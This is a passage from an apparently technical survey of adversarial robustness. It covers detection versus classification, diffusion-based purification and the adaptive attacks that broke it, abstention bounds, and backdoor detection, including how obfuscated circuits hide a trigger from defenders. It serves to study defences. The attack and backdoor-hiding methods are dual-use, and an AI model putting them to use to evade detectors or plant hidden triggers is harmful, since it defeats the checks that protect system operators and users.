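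This is a cautious estimate, because it counts an input twice if two things go wrong with it. For example, *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* reports a detector with a false alarm rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and a clean error rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 4. These rates add up to 44%, so the detector's robust accuracy should be at least 56%, which implies a classifier that is at least 56% accurate at distance 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of was 10% accurate at that distance. The detector's MNIST results were even stranger, because the budget of 8.9 was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could swap in a real example of a different digit.

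For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier much more robust than the best known. One of the clearest cases is a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller, Wang and Kesidis. Its results at an L2 distance of 2.9 imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, compared with 30% for the best actual classifier. The PixelCNN detector that caught 99.7% of attacks not designed to evade it at 8/255 would also imply an implausibly robust classifier. If it has a 1% false alarm rate and is paired with a classifier that is 92% accurate on clean images, it implies about 91% robust accuracy at 4/255, where Tramèr's best classifier had 79%.

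The detectors in these papers were probably weaker than they appeared. The other explanation, that the papers had made a breakthrough in robust classification without mentioning it, is much less likely. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and Tramèr treated those results as if they covered every attack within ε. His check doesn't contradict a paper that claimed only that its detector caught certain known attacks. But several of the detectors, including those of Feinman and colleagues and Grosse and colleagues, had already failed when Carlini and Wagner designed attacks against them.

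The theorem yields a slow classifier, so a good detector might exist without implying anything surprising if slow classifiers can be far more robust than fast ones. Tramèr admits that nobody has ruled this out, but he cites evidence against it. Adversarial training already achieves 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the shortfall on new images seems to come from too little data rather than too little computation. His construction also uses its extra computing time only when classifying inputs, after training, which gives it less scope than a classifier with unlimited training time.

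### Does the comparison still hold?

Classifiers have improved since then, though not dramatically. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. In late 2020, its best result on CIFAR-10 was 65.87% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the current best as 75.28%, from a 2024 model, and the leaderboard has no newer entries than that year's. For an L2 budget of 0.5, the best result rose from 80.53% to 87.28%. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, the best result is now 62.12%.

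These budgets differ from the ones in Tramèr's check, but accuracy at one budget still sets an upper limit on accuracy at any larger one, because the larger budget allows every attack that the smaller one does. For the same reason, a classifier can't be more accurate under attack than on clean images. The table applies this reasoning to Miller and colleagues' detector, two other detectors described earlier, and three more that Tramèr checked, by Ma and Liu, Hendrycks and Gimpel, and Yin and colleagues.

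| Detector | Dataset and ε | Robust accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best classifier in Tramèr's check | Upper limit for classifiers listed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10, L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% | 95% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% | 75% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% | 62% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% | 87% |
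| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% | 87% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% | 87% |

No classifier on the leaderboard has yet reached the first four claims. The last two are less clear, because the leaderboard tests L2 robustness only at 0.5, and accuracy at about 1.4 must be much lower. Feinman and colleagues' 43% was only seven points ahead, and a newer classifier may well have passed it. Miller and colleagues' 75% was 45 points ahead, and that gap is unlikely to have closed when the best result at 0.5 rose by only seven points. At least one other claim is probably no longer surprising. Ma and Liu's results on ImageNet implied 68% at 1/255, and today's best model reaches 62% at 4/255.

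The comparison mostly holds, and may continue to for some time. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of many sizes on up to 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images to measure how robust accuracy grew. Their best model reached 74% robust accuracy at 8/255. Extrapolating the trend, they predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

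Human accuracy also levels off near 90%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label. An altered horse may look like something else to people, and a model that gives the same answer as the volunteers is then marked wrong, because the definition takes the label from the original image. This is consistent with the wide gaps between classes that Yang and colleagues measured. A classifier that had the locations of real images could still trace the altered image back to a horse, even though a person wouldn't call it one.

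By Tramèr's theorem, a CIFAR-10 detector with more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply that some classifier beats both this ceiling and the volunteers at 8/255. A stronger attack will probably break any detector claimed to be this accurate.

### Certified detectors

Attacks can only show that a defence is weak, so a stronger attack could still lower any of the figures above. *Certified* defences avoid this problem. For each input, they try to prove that the model's answer stays the same everywhere within a given distance of that input. Their certified accuracy counts only the inputs for which the proof succeeds.

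A certified classifier also gives a practical version of the converse theorem. The detector tries to certify the input at ε/2, outputs the classifier's label if the proof succeeds, and rejects the input otherwise. This avoids a slow search, but the detector will reject some inputs on which the classifier is stable, because the proof methods aren't perfect.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the theorem turns it into a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues had separately built a fast certified detector, which reached 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the fast detector had 32% at 16/255. We would expect such similar results if detection at ε and classification at ε/2 were equally hard in practice. Tramèr warns against reading too much into them, because a slow method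 might well beat the fast ones for certified defences. With unlimited computing time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget.

### Where the equivalence stops

The search in the first construction could be too slow to run in practice. A neural network's accepted inputs can form a very irregular region, and finding one near x′ is intractable in general. Tramèr thinks an efficient version of the theorem is unlikely, at least with this construction. So a fast robust detector could exist for a task that has no fast robust classifier. Some researchers have used cryptographic assumptions to construct tasks in which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, but those results don't extend to detectors.

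An imperfect search would still be useful. If the detector is robust, any accepted input that the search finds near an attacked image has the right label, so a search that fails half the time still gives the right label the other half. In the converse construction, a failed search is more dangerous because the detector then accepts an input it should have rejected.

The factor of two also matters in practice. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr used for comparison was 79% accurate at 4/255 but 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. A defender who can abstain may therefore be much better off than one who must always answer. However, converting the best classifier on the leaderboard into a detector would reduce the share of clean images it handles correctly from 93.6% to 75%, while preserving its 75% robust accuracy up to 16/255.

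Finally, the proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not apply to attacks with *adversarial patches*. In these attacks, the attacker may change the pixels in one small region in any way, for example by adding a sticker, and the budget is the size of that region. Suppose a sticker in the top left corner turns x into x′, and the search finds an accepted input z that differs from x′ by a sticker in the bottom right. A single patch covering both corners would have to cover nearly the whole image. A detector that is robust to one patch of twice the size therefore offers no guarantee about z, and the proof fails at the step where it adds the two distances. A detector for patches might be much easier to build than a classifier that withstands them.

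### Purification as an approximate search

Defenders had been running a rough version of this search for years before Tramèr's theorem, in the form of purification, which PixelDefend used to repair inputs before classifying them. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, write the task as an inference about the unknown clean image x behind an input x′:

$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|x - x'\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal R(x).$$

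The first term keeps the answer close to the input. The second is small for images that resemble real ones, and λ sets the balance between them. Tramèr's search uses a hard limit on distance and a detector that either accepts or rejects an input, whereas here both conditions are matters of degree.

MagNet (Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen, 2017) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Training on real images should make the autoencoder drop details that real images don't have. MagNet rejected inputs that changed a lot in reconstruction and classified the reconstructions of the rest. Carlini and Wagner broke it the same year. Defense-GAN (Samangouei and colleagues, 2018) adjusted an image generator's input numbers until its output was as close as possible to the suspicious image. This is the relabelling method that Fawzi and colleagues analysed, with a trained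 generator in place of the true set of real examples.

These defences fell behind adversarial training, especially against adaptive attacks. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the generative models of the time. Some never produced certain kinds of real image, some produced poor images, and some had too little randomness. Diffusion models seemed to solve these problems.

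### Adding noise and taking it away

Nie and colleagues' method, DiffPure, has two steps. It first mixes the input with random noise:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\; x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, I).$$

The number α is 1 when there is no noise and approaches 0 as the noise increases. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and the classifier labels the result. The noise is meant to hide the attacker's small, precise changes but leave the outline of the object visible, so that the model restores the object without the changes.

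With a perfect diffusion model this would be a randomised form of Tramèr's search. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, cite a formula by Xiao and colleagues for the probability that such a purifier turns x′ into a particular image x:

$$P(x \mid x') \;\propto\; p(x)\, \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|x-x'\|^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The purifier can only produce real examples, because p(x) is zero for anything else, and it is much more likely to produce ones close to the input. On the number line, suppose real values are spread evenly over the two intervals and the attacker has moved 1.0 to 1.3. The formula then gives a value from the wrong interval about once in a million tries with α = 0.9, and about once in eight with α = 0.5.

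A perfect purifier should therefore use as little noise as possible. Actual purifiers need more, because a trained denoiser tends to preserve the attacker's changes unless the noise hides them. *DiffAttack* (2023) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack was highest at a moderate noise level.

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems, which guarantee less than they may seem to. The first shows that the difference between the distributions of clean and attacked images, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can only shrink as noise increases. But this is true of any two distributions, including those of cat and dog photographs. For the normal distributions N(0,1) and N(2,1), adding noise with variance 3 cuts the divergence from 2 to 0.5, whether they represent clean and attacked inputs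 or two classes that the defender needs to tell apart.

The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean original:

$$\|\hat x - x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + C\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\alpha} - 1} + \gamma\, C_s.$$

Here δ is the attacker's perturbation, C depends on the number of pixel values and on how certain the bound should be, γ grows with the amount of noise, and C_s limits the size of the model's corrections. The right side is never smaller than ‖δ‖, and it grows as noise is added. For a CIFAR-10 image with α = 0.9 and 95% certainty, the middle term alone is about 27. A perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 3.5 on the same scale (pixel values from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models). The theorem thus allows the purified image to be much farther from the original than the attacked image was. It explains why too much noise is harmful, but it doesn't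 guarantee that purification removes an attack.

The case for DiffPure therefore rested on experiments, and at first the results looked very good. Against AutoAttack, it beat adversarial training by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10, reaching roughly 71% robust accuracy, and by up to 7.68 points on ImageNet. Against kinds of attack that the adversarially trained models had not been trained on, its advantage was as large as 36 points. It also worked with existing classifiers without retraining them.

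### How the figures fell

Testing a purifier properly is hard because the attacker needs gradients through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. The noise also differs on every run, so a change that works once may not work again. Nie and colleagues saved memory by solving a second equation to approximate the gradients. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether attacks developed for adversarial training were the right test and proposed new guidelines.

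*ADBM* (2024) calculated the full gradients by recomputing the intermediate steps instead of storing them, and averaged the attack over many draws of the noise. Against this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.83%, which put it well behind adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.49%.

The next problem was that most evaluations purified each attacked image only once before checking the label. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that an attacker can often submit the same image again. If purification fails on an image 20% of the time, a single test will usually count the image as safe, but ten submissions have an 89% chance of getting it through at least once. When Kassis and colleagues allowed for repeated submissions, corrected errors they had found in earlier gradient code, and averaged over as many as 128 noise draws, robust accuracy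 fell below 17.19%.

As a fix, they also proposed purifying several copies of each input and taking a majority vote. An image that fails 20% of the time would fail a vote among 11 copies only about 1% of the time. Voting restored some robustness against attacks with the usual budgets, but it didn't help against their last attack, which makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels instead of large changes to a few. That attack brought robust accuracy to about 0%. It is designed to be hard to see and isn't tied to a fixed ε, so the 0% isn't directly comparable to the 75% for adversarial training.

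Kassis and colleagues explain these failures with a theorem. The denoiser is a neural network with errors that an attacker can find, so an attack that follows gradients through the purifier steers the purifier's output. The theorem is largely a rewriting of the attack's gradient, and their measurements are better evidence. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it fits what happened to density models, where attackers looked for inputs that both the classifier and the density model got wrong.

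Other work casts doubt on whether purifiers find the nearby real example. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who also knows the random numbers they will use. It concludes that purifiers are robust mainly because this randomness hides the effective directions of attack, and that they have little ability to remove a perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they rarely return an attacked image to the clean original, and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation.

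Some purifiers have robustness certificates, but Kassis and colleagues note that these cover only small L2 perturbations and need thousands of random samples for each input.

Research on purification continues all the same. Wesego and Rooshenas's TARO runs the denoiser at two or three noise levels at once. The noisiest version provides an outline that an attack can't easily influence, and the less noisy ones put back details such as texture. If u_c is the coarse result and u_f the fine one, the image moves towards

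$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c),$$

where γ now sets how much detail to restore. Wesego and Rooshenas tested it against several adaptive attacks and report that it withstood those in the L∞ metric better than earlier purifiers did, but that L2 perturbations were harder to remove. They also found that purifiers of this kind, which optimise the image step by step, can look far more robust than they are if the attack doesn't follow gradients properly through the optimisation. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate diffusion purifiers and that a repeated gradient attack averaged over the noise is more effective, but still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that its results are comparable with those of adversarial training.

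## What does a defender gain from knowing the distribution, seeing many inputs or inspecting the model?

A defender who judges one input at a time from a finite sample lacks much useful information. One way to find out which missing information matters most is to supply each kind separately and see how much the defender improves. Theorists have worked out guarantees for defenders who see a whole batch of inputs before deciding, who know the data distribution exactly, or who can inspect the model.

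Most of these results set no perturbation budget, so the attacker may submit any input. They assume instead that a fixed rule gives every possible input a true label, and that this rule belongs to a known class, such as rules that label inputs positive inside some interval and negative outside it. As in the error-region definition, a model errs when its answer differs from the input's own true label, whether or not a real example lies nearby.

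### Waiting for the whole batch

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the defender see all the inputs before choosing which ones to answer. Events happen in this order:

1. The defender trains a classifier h on n labelled real examples.
2. The attacker takes n new real examples and replaces as many as they like with other inputs. The attacker knows the training data, the classifier, the true rule and the defender's algorithm.
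3. The defender sees the resulting batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to answer and which to reject.

The defender wants to give few wrong answers and reject few real examples. It can't promise to reject few inputs overall, because the whole batch might be an attack. But if the attacker replaces 10% of the batch, the share rejected rises by at most 10 percentage points.

In a closely related version, called *PQ learning*, training examples come from a distribution P and test inputs from any other distribution Q. A learner succeeds if the sum of its rejection rate on P and its error rate on Q is small, whatever P and Q are.

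Intervals on the number line show why the batch helps. Suppose some of the training examples are positive. The true interval then includes everything between the lowest and highest positive examples, and it ends before the nearest negative example on either side. The defender can reject inputs that fall in the two gaps where the ends must lie and classify all other inputs correctly.

The problem is harder when all the training examples are negative, because the true interval may then lie in any gap between two neighbouring examples. Goldwasser and colleagues reject all inputs in any gap that contains more than k inputs from the batch, and answer "negative" everywhere else. Because the true interval fits inside one gap, the defender makes at most k mistakes.

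With 10,000 training examples, a batch of 10,000 and k = 100, that is at most 1% of the batch. Fewer than 100 gaps can hold more than 100 inputs each, so the attacker can't make the defender reject many gaps. If the examples come from a continuous distribution, even the 100 largest gaps would contain only about 5.6% of new real examples.

A rule that judges inputs one at a time has no such protection. Suppose it answers "negative" for some number that isn't in the training sample. The true interval could be a tiny one around that number. If it is, an attacker who knows this can submit the number 10,000 times and get a wrong answer every time. To be safe whatever the true interval is, the rule would have to reject every number outside the sample, including practically every new real example.

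The same attack works on photographs or emails. Even if a fixed rule rarely errs, an attacker who finds one input that it wrongly accepts can keep submitting it. The "test set attack" described earlier is one way to find such an input.

### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

Rejectron, the general algorithm from Goldwasser and colleagues, works for any class of rules that a computer can search efficiently. Let τ be the share of wrong answers that the defender will tolerate.

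1. Train h, a rule from the class that fits every training label.
2. Search the class for a rule c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining batch inputs as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share τ of the batch, reject every input on which they differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and use h to answer whatever is left.

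The true rule also fits every training label, so the search in step 2 always includes it. If h were wrong on more than a fraction τ of the batch, the true rule would disagree with h that often and the algorithm would not stop, so when it does stop, the fraction of wrong answers is at most τ. Each round of rejections removes more than a fraction τ of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/τ rounds.

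Rejectron never rejects a training example, because every c agrees with h on all of them. New real examples come from the same distribution, so it should seldom reject those either. How often it does depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Intervals have d = 2, because they can label two numbers in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three numbers without the middle one.

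With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers in the batch and the share of the original real examples that Rejectron would reject are both at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2 (2n)}{n}} + \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Apart from the logarithms, this shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). For d = 10 and a million training examples, it is about 2%. In ordinary learning, where nobody tampers with the test inputs, the error shrinks in proportion to d/n, which is 0.001% for the same numbers if we ignore constants and logarithms. Halving the losses therefore takes about four times as much data when the test inputs can be arbitrary, compared with twice as much in ordinary learning.

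Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on √(d/n) for every class by more than constant and logarithmic factors. They also prove that extra training data can't make up for a small batch. If the batch has m inputs and m is smaller than n, the unavoidable loss for some classes is proportional to √(d/m).

They tested the idea on eight handwritten lower-case letters. The attacker found a misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 near-copies of it, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 levels out of 256. The test set was half near-copies and half ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that decides separately for each input whether to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on this test set.

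A simplified version of Rejectron, their batch method, did much better. It trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images, then rejects those that are clearly test images. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. This was a mild test, because thousands of nearly identical images are easy for such a classifier to detect, but Rejectron's guarantee doesn't require the inputs to be alike. Rejectron also goes further than the two-sample tests described earlier, which can show that a batch is unusual but can't reliably identify the inputs responsible.

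The guarantee is harder to apply to image recognition. It assumes that some rule in the class is always right. If the best rule errs on a share η of inputs, then for some classes of rules no learner can guarantee that its errors and false rejections add up to less than √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. A network large enough to fit any labelling of its training images has a VC dimension at least as large as the number of those images, and the guarantee's bound then exceeds 100%.

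The defender must also be able to wait. This suits a platform that checks the day's uploads every night, but not a self-driving car.

### Inputs that arrive one by one

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) lets the defender respond to each input without waiting for more. One input arrives in each of T rounds. The attacker either injects a chosen input or lets the data distribution produce a real example. The defender answers 0 or 1, or abstains, and then sees the true label, but never finds out which inputs the attacker injected.

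Wrong answers count against the defender in every round, but abstentions count only when the input is a real example. The defender can therefore abstain on any number of injected inputs without penalty. The injected inputs must still follow the same labelling rule as the real ones.

In the setting Goel and colleagues study, the defender may answer an injected input as long as the answer is correct, and it learns something from each wrong answer. It therefore doesn't have to recognise an outlier from a single sample, a task they call "nearly impossible".

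A cut-off on the number line illustrates the benefit of knowing the distribution. Suppose real examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 above some unknown cut-off and 0 below it. If the defender had to label every input, an attacker could always submit the midpoint of the range where the cut-off might still lie. The defender could only guess, and would keep making mistakes for as long as the attack lasted.

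Suppose the defender can now abstain and will receive 100 million inputs. Let w be the width of the range where the cut-off might still lie. The defender knows the right answer for every number outside this range, and a real example falls inside it with probability w.

While w is at least one in 100 million, the defender answers everything. For a number inside the range, it gives the answer that would be right for more of the possible cut-offs, so a wrong answer rules out at least half of the range. After at most 27 mistakes, w is below one in 100 million, and the defender then abstains on every number inside the range. The attacker can submit such numbers forever without causing another mistake, and on average fewer than one real example will fall in the range.

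So the defender takes risks while it would learn a lot from a mistake, and abstains once real examples have become very unlikely to fall in the uncertain range. It never works out which inputs are attacks, but it needs to know the distribution to tell how many real examples the uncertain range contains.

### One number for the remaining uncertainty

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, extend this strategy to any class of rules with a finite VC dimension. Let V be the set of rules that the defender has not yet ruled out, and let ρₖ(V) be the probability that rules in V can label k fresh real examples in every possible way. For the cut-off, ρ₁ is w, and ρ₂ is zero because no cut-off gives the higher of two numbers the label 0 and the lower one the label 1. Always, ρ₀ = 1. The *potential* combines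 these probabilities into one number:

$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V).$$

The constant β sets the balance between mistakes and abstentions. For each new input x, the defender calculates what the potential would become if the label of x were 0 and if it were 1. If both values are more than three-quarters of the current potential, the defender abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger value.

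A wrong answer means that the label with the smaller value was the true one, so the potential falls by at least a quarter. The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ, and it can't fall below 1 because the true rule always remains in V. The number of mistakes M therefore satisfies

$$\left(\tfrac34\right)^M (1+\beta)^d \ge 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}.$$

Abstentions need a different argument, because they don't have to lower the potential. If V can label a set of k real examples in every way when x has the label 0, and also when x has the label 1, then V can label the larger set that includes x in every way. The defender abstains only when the probabilities of such larger sets for x, added up over every k with the same weights βᵏ as before, exceed Θ/2.

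When x is a real example, such a larger set has average probability ρₖ₊₁(V). The potential includes this probability with weight βᵏ⁺¹, which is β times its weight in the total. The average total is therefore at most Θ/β, so the total exceeds Θ/2 with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds, the defender abstains on at most 2T/β real examples on average.

With β = T, this comes to two abstentions, regardless of the class or the number of inputs the attacker injects. The number of mistakes grows in proportion to d log T. For d = 10 and 100 million inputs, it is at most 640. Goel and colleagues had used the same probabilities ρₖ but dealt with one value of k at a time. Their bound on mistakes grew with d² instead of d.

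### When the distribution is unknown

A defender who doesn't know the distribution might estimate these probabilities from past inputs. In the cut-off example, the defender could hide each past label in turn and count how often the others leave it undetermined. An attacker can easily distort this estimate by submitting many copies of one number. The other copies determine each copy's label, so the copies increase the total number of inputs without adding to the count of undetermined labels. The estimated uncertainty falls towards zero, although the defender has learned nothing.

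Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension d. They assume the attacker fixes all the injected inputs and their positions in advance. Over T inputs, the learner's mistakes and false abstentions both grow roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues improved this to √(dT) later the same year.

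Their method counts the sets of past inputs whose labels remain undetermined, without dividing by the number of inputs, so adding copies can't lower the count. To limit abstentions, they rely on real examples being equally likely to arrive in any order. They prove that in any history, only a limited number of inputs would have led to an abstention if moved to the end, so the latest real example is unlikely to be one of them. This argument fails if the attacker can react to earlier real examples, because the injected inputs then depend on the order in which those examples arrived.

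The table shows how the bounds have changed. It leaves out constants, and also the logarithms in the third row.

| Date | Distribution | Attacker | Mistakes | False abstentions, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | known | may react | d² log T | d |
| November 2026 | known | may react | d log T | 2 |
| February 2026 | unknown | plans in advance | T^(3/4) | d² T^(3/4) |
| November 2026 | unknown | plans in advance | √(dT) | √(dT) |

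The last row gives equal weight to mistakes and abstentions, but a defender can reduce one by accepting more of the other. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, up to constants, no defender can achieve a better trade-off for every class.

Their proof builds on an argument by Edelman and Goel. Suppose 100 million inputs are divided into 10,000 blocks of 10,000. The inputs in each block are drawn at random from a fresh set of 10,000 items, exactly one of which has the label 1. One block, chosen at random, comes from the data distribution, and the attacker has prepared the others to look just like it.

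A defender who answers 0 to every unfamiliar item makes a mistake whenever the special item appears, which happens in about 63% of the blocks and gives about 6,300 mistakes. A defender who abstains on unfamiliar items until the special one appears makes no mistakes, but abstains about 4,300 times in the real block. A defender who knew the data distribution would recognise the real block, answer 0 there with at most one mistake, and abstain everywhere else without penalty.

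For d = 10 and 100 million inputs, √(dT) is about 31,600. A defender who doesn't know the distribution should therefore expect on the order of 30,000 mistakes and as many false abstentions, compared with at most 640 mistakes and two false abstentions for one who does. The estimates of 30,000 are rough because the formula leaves out constants. At this setting, Blanchard and colleagues prove an upper bound of about 220,000 mistakes and a lower bound of only about 31 on the total.

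Knowing the distribution still helps. Yu and Blanchard's lower bound for d = 1, which has better constants, implies that for some class and some attacker, a defender who doesn't know the distribution must expect at least 312 mistakes or at least 5,000 false abstentions in 100 million rounds. A defender who knows the distribution can keep to at most 64 mistakes and two false abstentions on the same class.

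Even 30,000 mistakes are only 0.03% of the inputs, and this share keeps falling as T grows. So a defender can keep the error rate low in the long run without knowing the distribution, if the attacker plans in advance. Against attackers who react, both 2026 papers have guarantees only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. Yu and Blanchard list the general case as an open question.

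All these results depend on feedback that many detectors never get. In the basic setting, the defender sees the true label after every round, even if it abstained. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch, where the correct answer is soon available. They also study a version in which abstaining hides the label. For attackers who plan in advance, the guarantees in that version are the same up to constants, but the defender must still be told whether each answer it gives was right, and an email filter may never receive corrections for some of its mistakes.

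The guarantees also apply to the whole series, not to any single input. Each of the 640 mistakes could be a successful attack, and the defender can't tell beforehand which answers will be wrong.

### A trigger that looks like any other input

In Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the defender again has to judge a single input, but it can inspect the model. Here the attacker tampers with the model and leaves the input alone. A *backdoor* is a hidden change that makes a model give a different answer on a particular input, called the trigger. The paper defines a game:

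1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f from a known class.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds another model f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share γ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

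The trigger is a random draw from the data distribution, so it is a real example. Density models, distances to the sample and even a perfect membership test therefore cannot detect it. The only evidence is in how the model processes the input.

The defender can use this evidence by drawing a sample of inputs, labeling them with the model it received, and training a new rule on them. It then applies the new rule to the suspicious input. If the sample is small enough, it will probably contain no input on which f and f* disagree. The new rule then tends to agree with f, so a disagreement with the received model suggests a backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

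Christiano and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong verdict is at most proportional to dγ, where d is again the VC dimension. With d = 10 and γ equal to one in a million, each sample would contain about 200,000 inputs and the verdict would be wrong at most about 0.015% of the time. They also prove that no defence can beat this bound by more than a constant factor on every distribution.

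Christiano and colleagues cite earlier work on backdoors that no efficient defender can detect from the model alone. This is a rare case where having one particular input makes the problem easier.

The guarantee relies on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick two equally natural models that disagree on one input and use that input as the trigger, and the defender couldn't tell which model was the original. An attacker who makes ordinary adversarial inputs chooses the input, usually after studying the model, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

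### Reading the depth of a decision tree

Training replacement models is slow, and for some models the defender can find the evidence without doing this. A decision tree classifies a string of bits by checking one bit at a time and branching left or right until it reaches a labelled leaf. Christiano and colleagues' defence for trees runs the suspicious input through the tree once and rejects it if the leaf it reaches is too deep. They prove that this works when the inputs are uniformly random strings.

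Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2^(−k), because k bits must all have the right values. The chance of reaching any leaf at depth 30 or more is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. A defender who rejects inputs that reach these leaves will have almost no false alarms.

Suppose the trigger reaches depth k in the original tree and depth k* in the altered one. Any other input that follows both paths also gets different answers from the two trees. Such inputs make up at least 2^(−(k + k*)) of all inputs. If the attacker may change the answer for at most 2^(−60) of all inputs, then k + k* must be at least 60. The trigger is random, so its depth in the original tree is almost certainly below 30. Its depth in the altered tree must then be above 30, so the defender rejects it.

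The attacker can't avoid this, because a tree needs a long path to single out so few inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic*, because it depends on how the model reaches its answer. The feature-based detectors described earlier also use the model's internals, but an adversarial input need not leave the traces they detect.

A similar defence may not exist for more complex models. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the class contains all Boolean circuits of polynomial size. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that programs can be scrambled efficiently so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker scrambles both the original circuit and the altered one to hide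 the part of the altered circuit that singles out the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but that trained networks may well be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also suggest that a defender with access to the whole training process might have enough information to find the trigger anyway.

### Attacks that efficient defenders cannot recognise

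Cryptography also limits defenders who face altered inputs and not altered models. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, which they revised in October 2026, assume that secure public-key encryption exists. They prove that there are then classification tasks with two labels that are easy to learn from real examples, but for which an efficient attacker can produce inputs with two properties:

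- Every efficient defender gets the label wrong almost half the time or more, so it can do essentially no better than guessing.
- Every efficient defender flags these inputs almost exactly as often as it flags real examples.

"Efficient" means that the computation needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The attacker doesn't need to see the defender's model, and may submit inputs at any distance from real examples. The result also holds if the defender receives a batch of such inputs. Gluch and colleagues also show how to extend any two-label classification task into one with this weakness, by adding encrypted data to its inputs without changing the labels of real examples. They constructed these tasks for the proof, so the theorem doesn't establish that ordinary photographs or emails have the same weakness.

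## What does nearness to a real example mean for text given to a language model?

Gluch and colleagues proved their cryptographic limit for specially constructed tasks, but ordinary text raises other difficulties. A *language model* is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and a *prompt* is the text given to it, such as a question to a chatbot. The model reads the prompt as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Because tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, an attacker can't change one slightly, the way they can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure the distance between two prompts.

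### Three candidate measures

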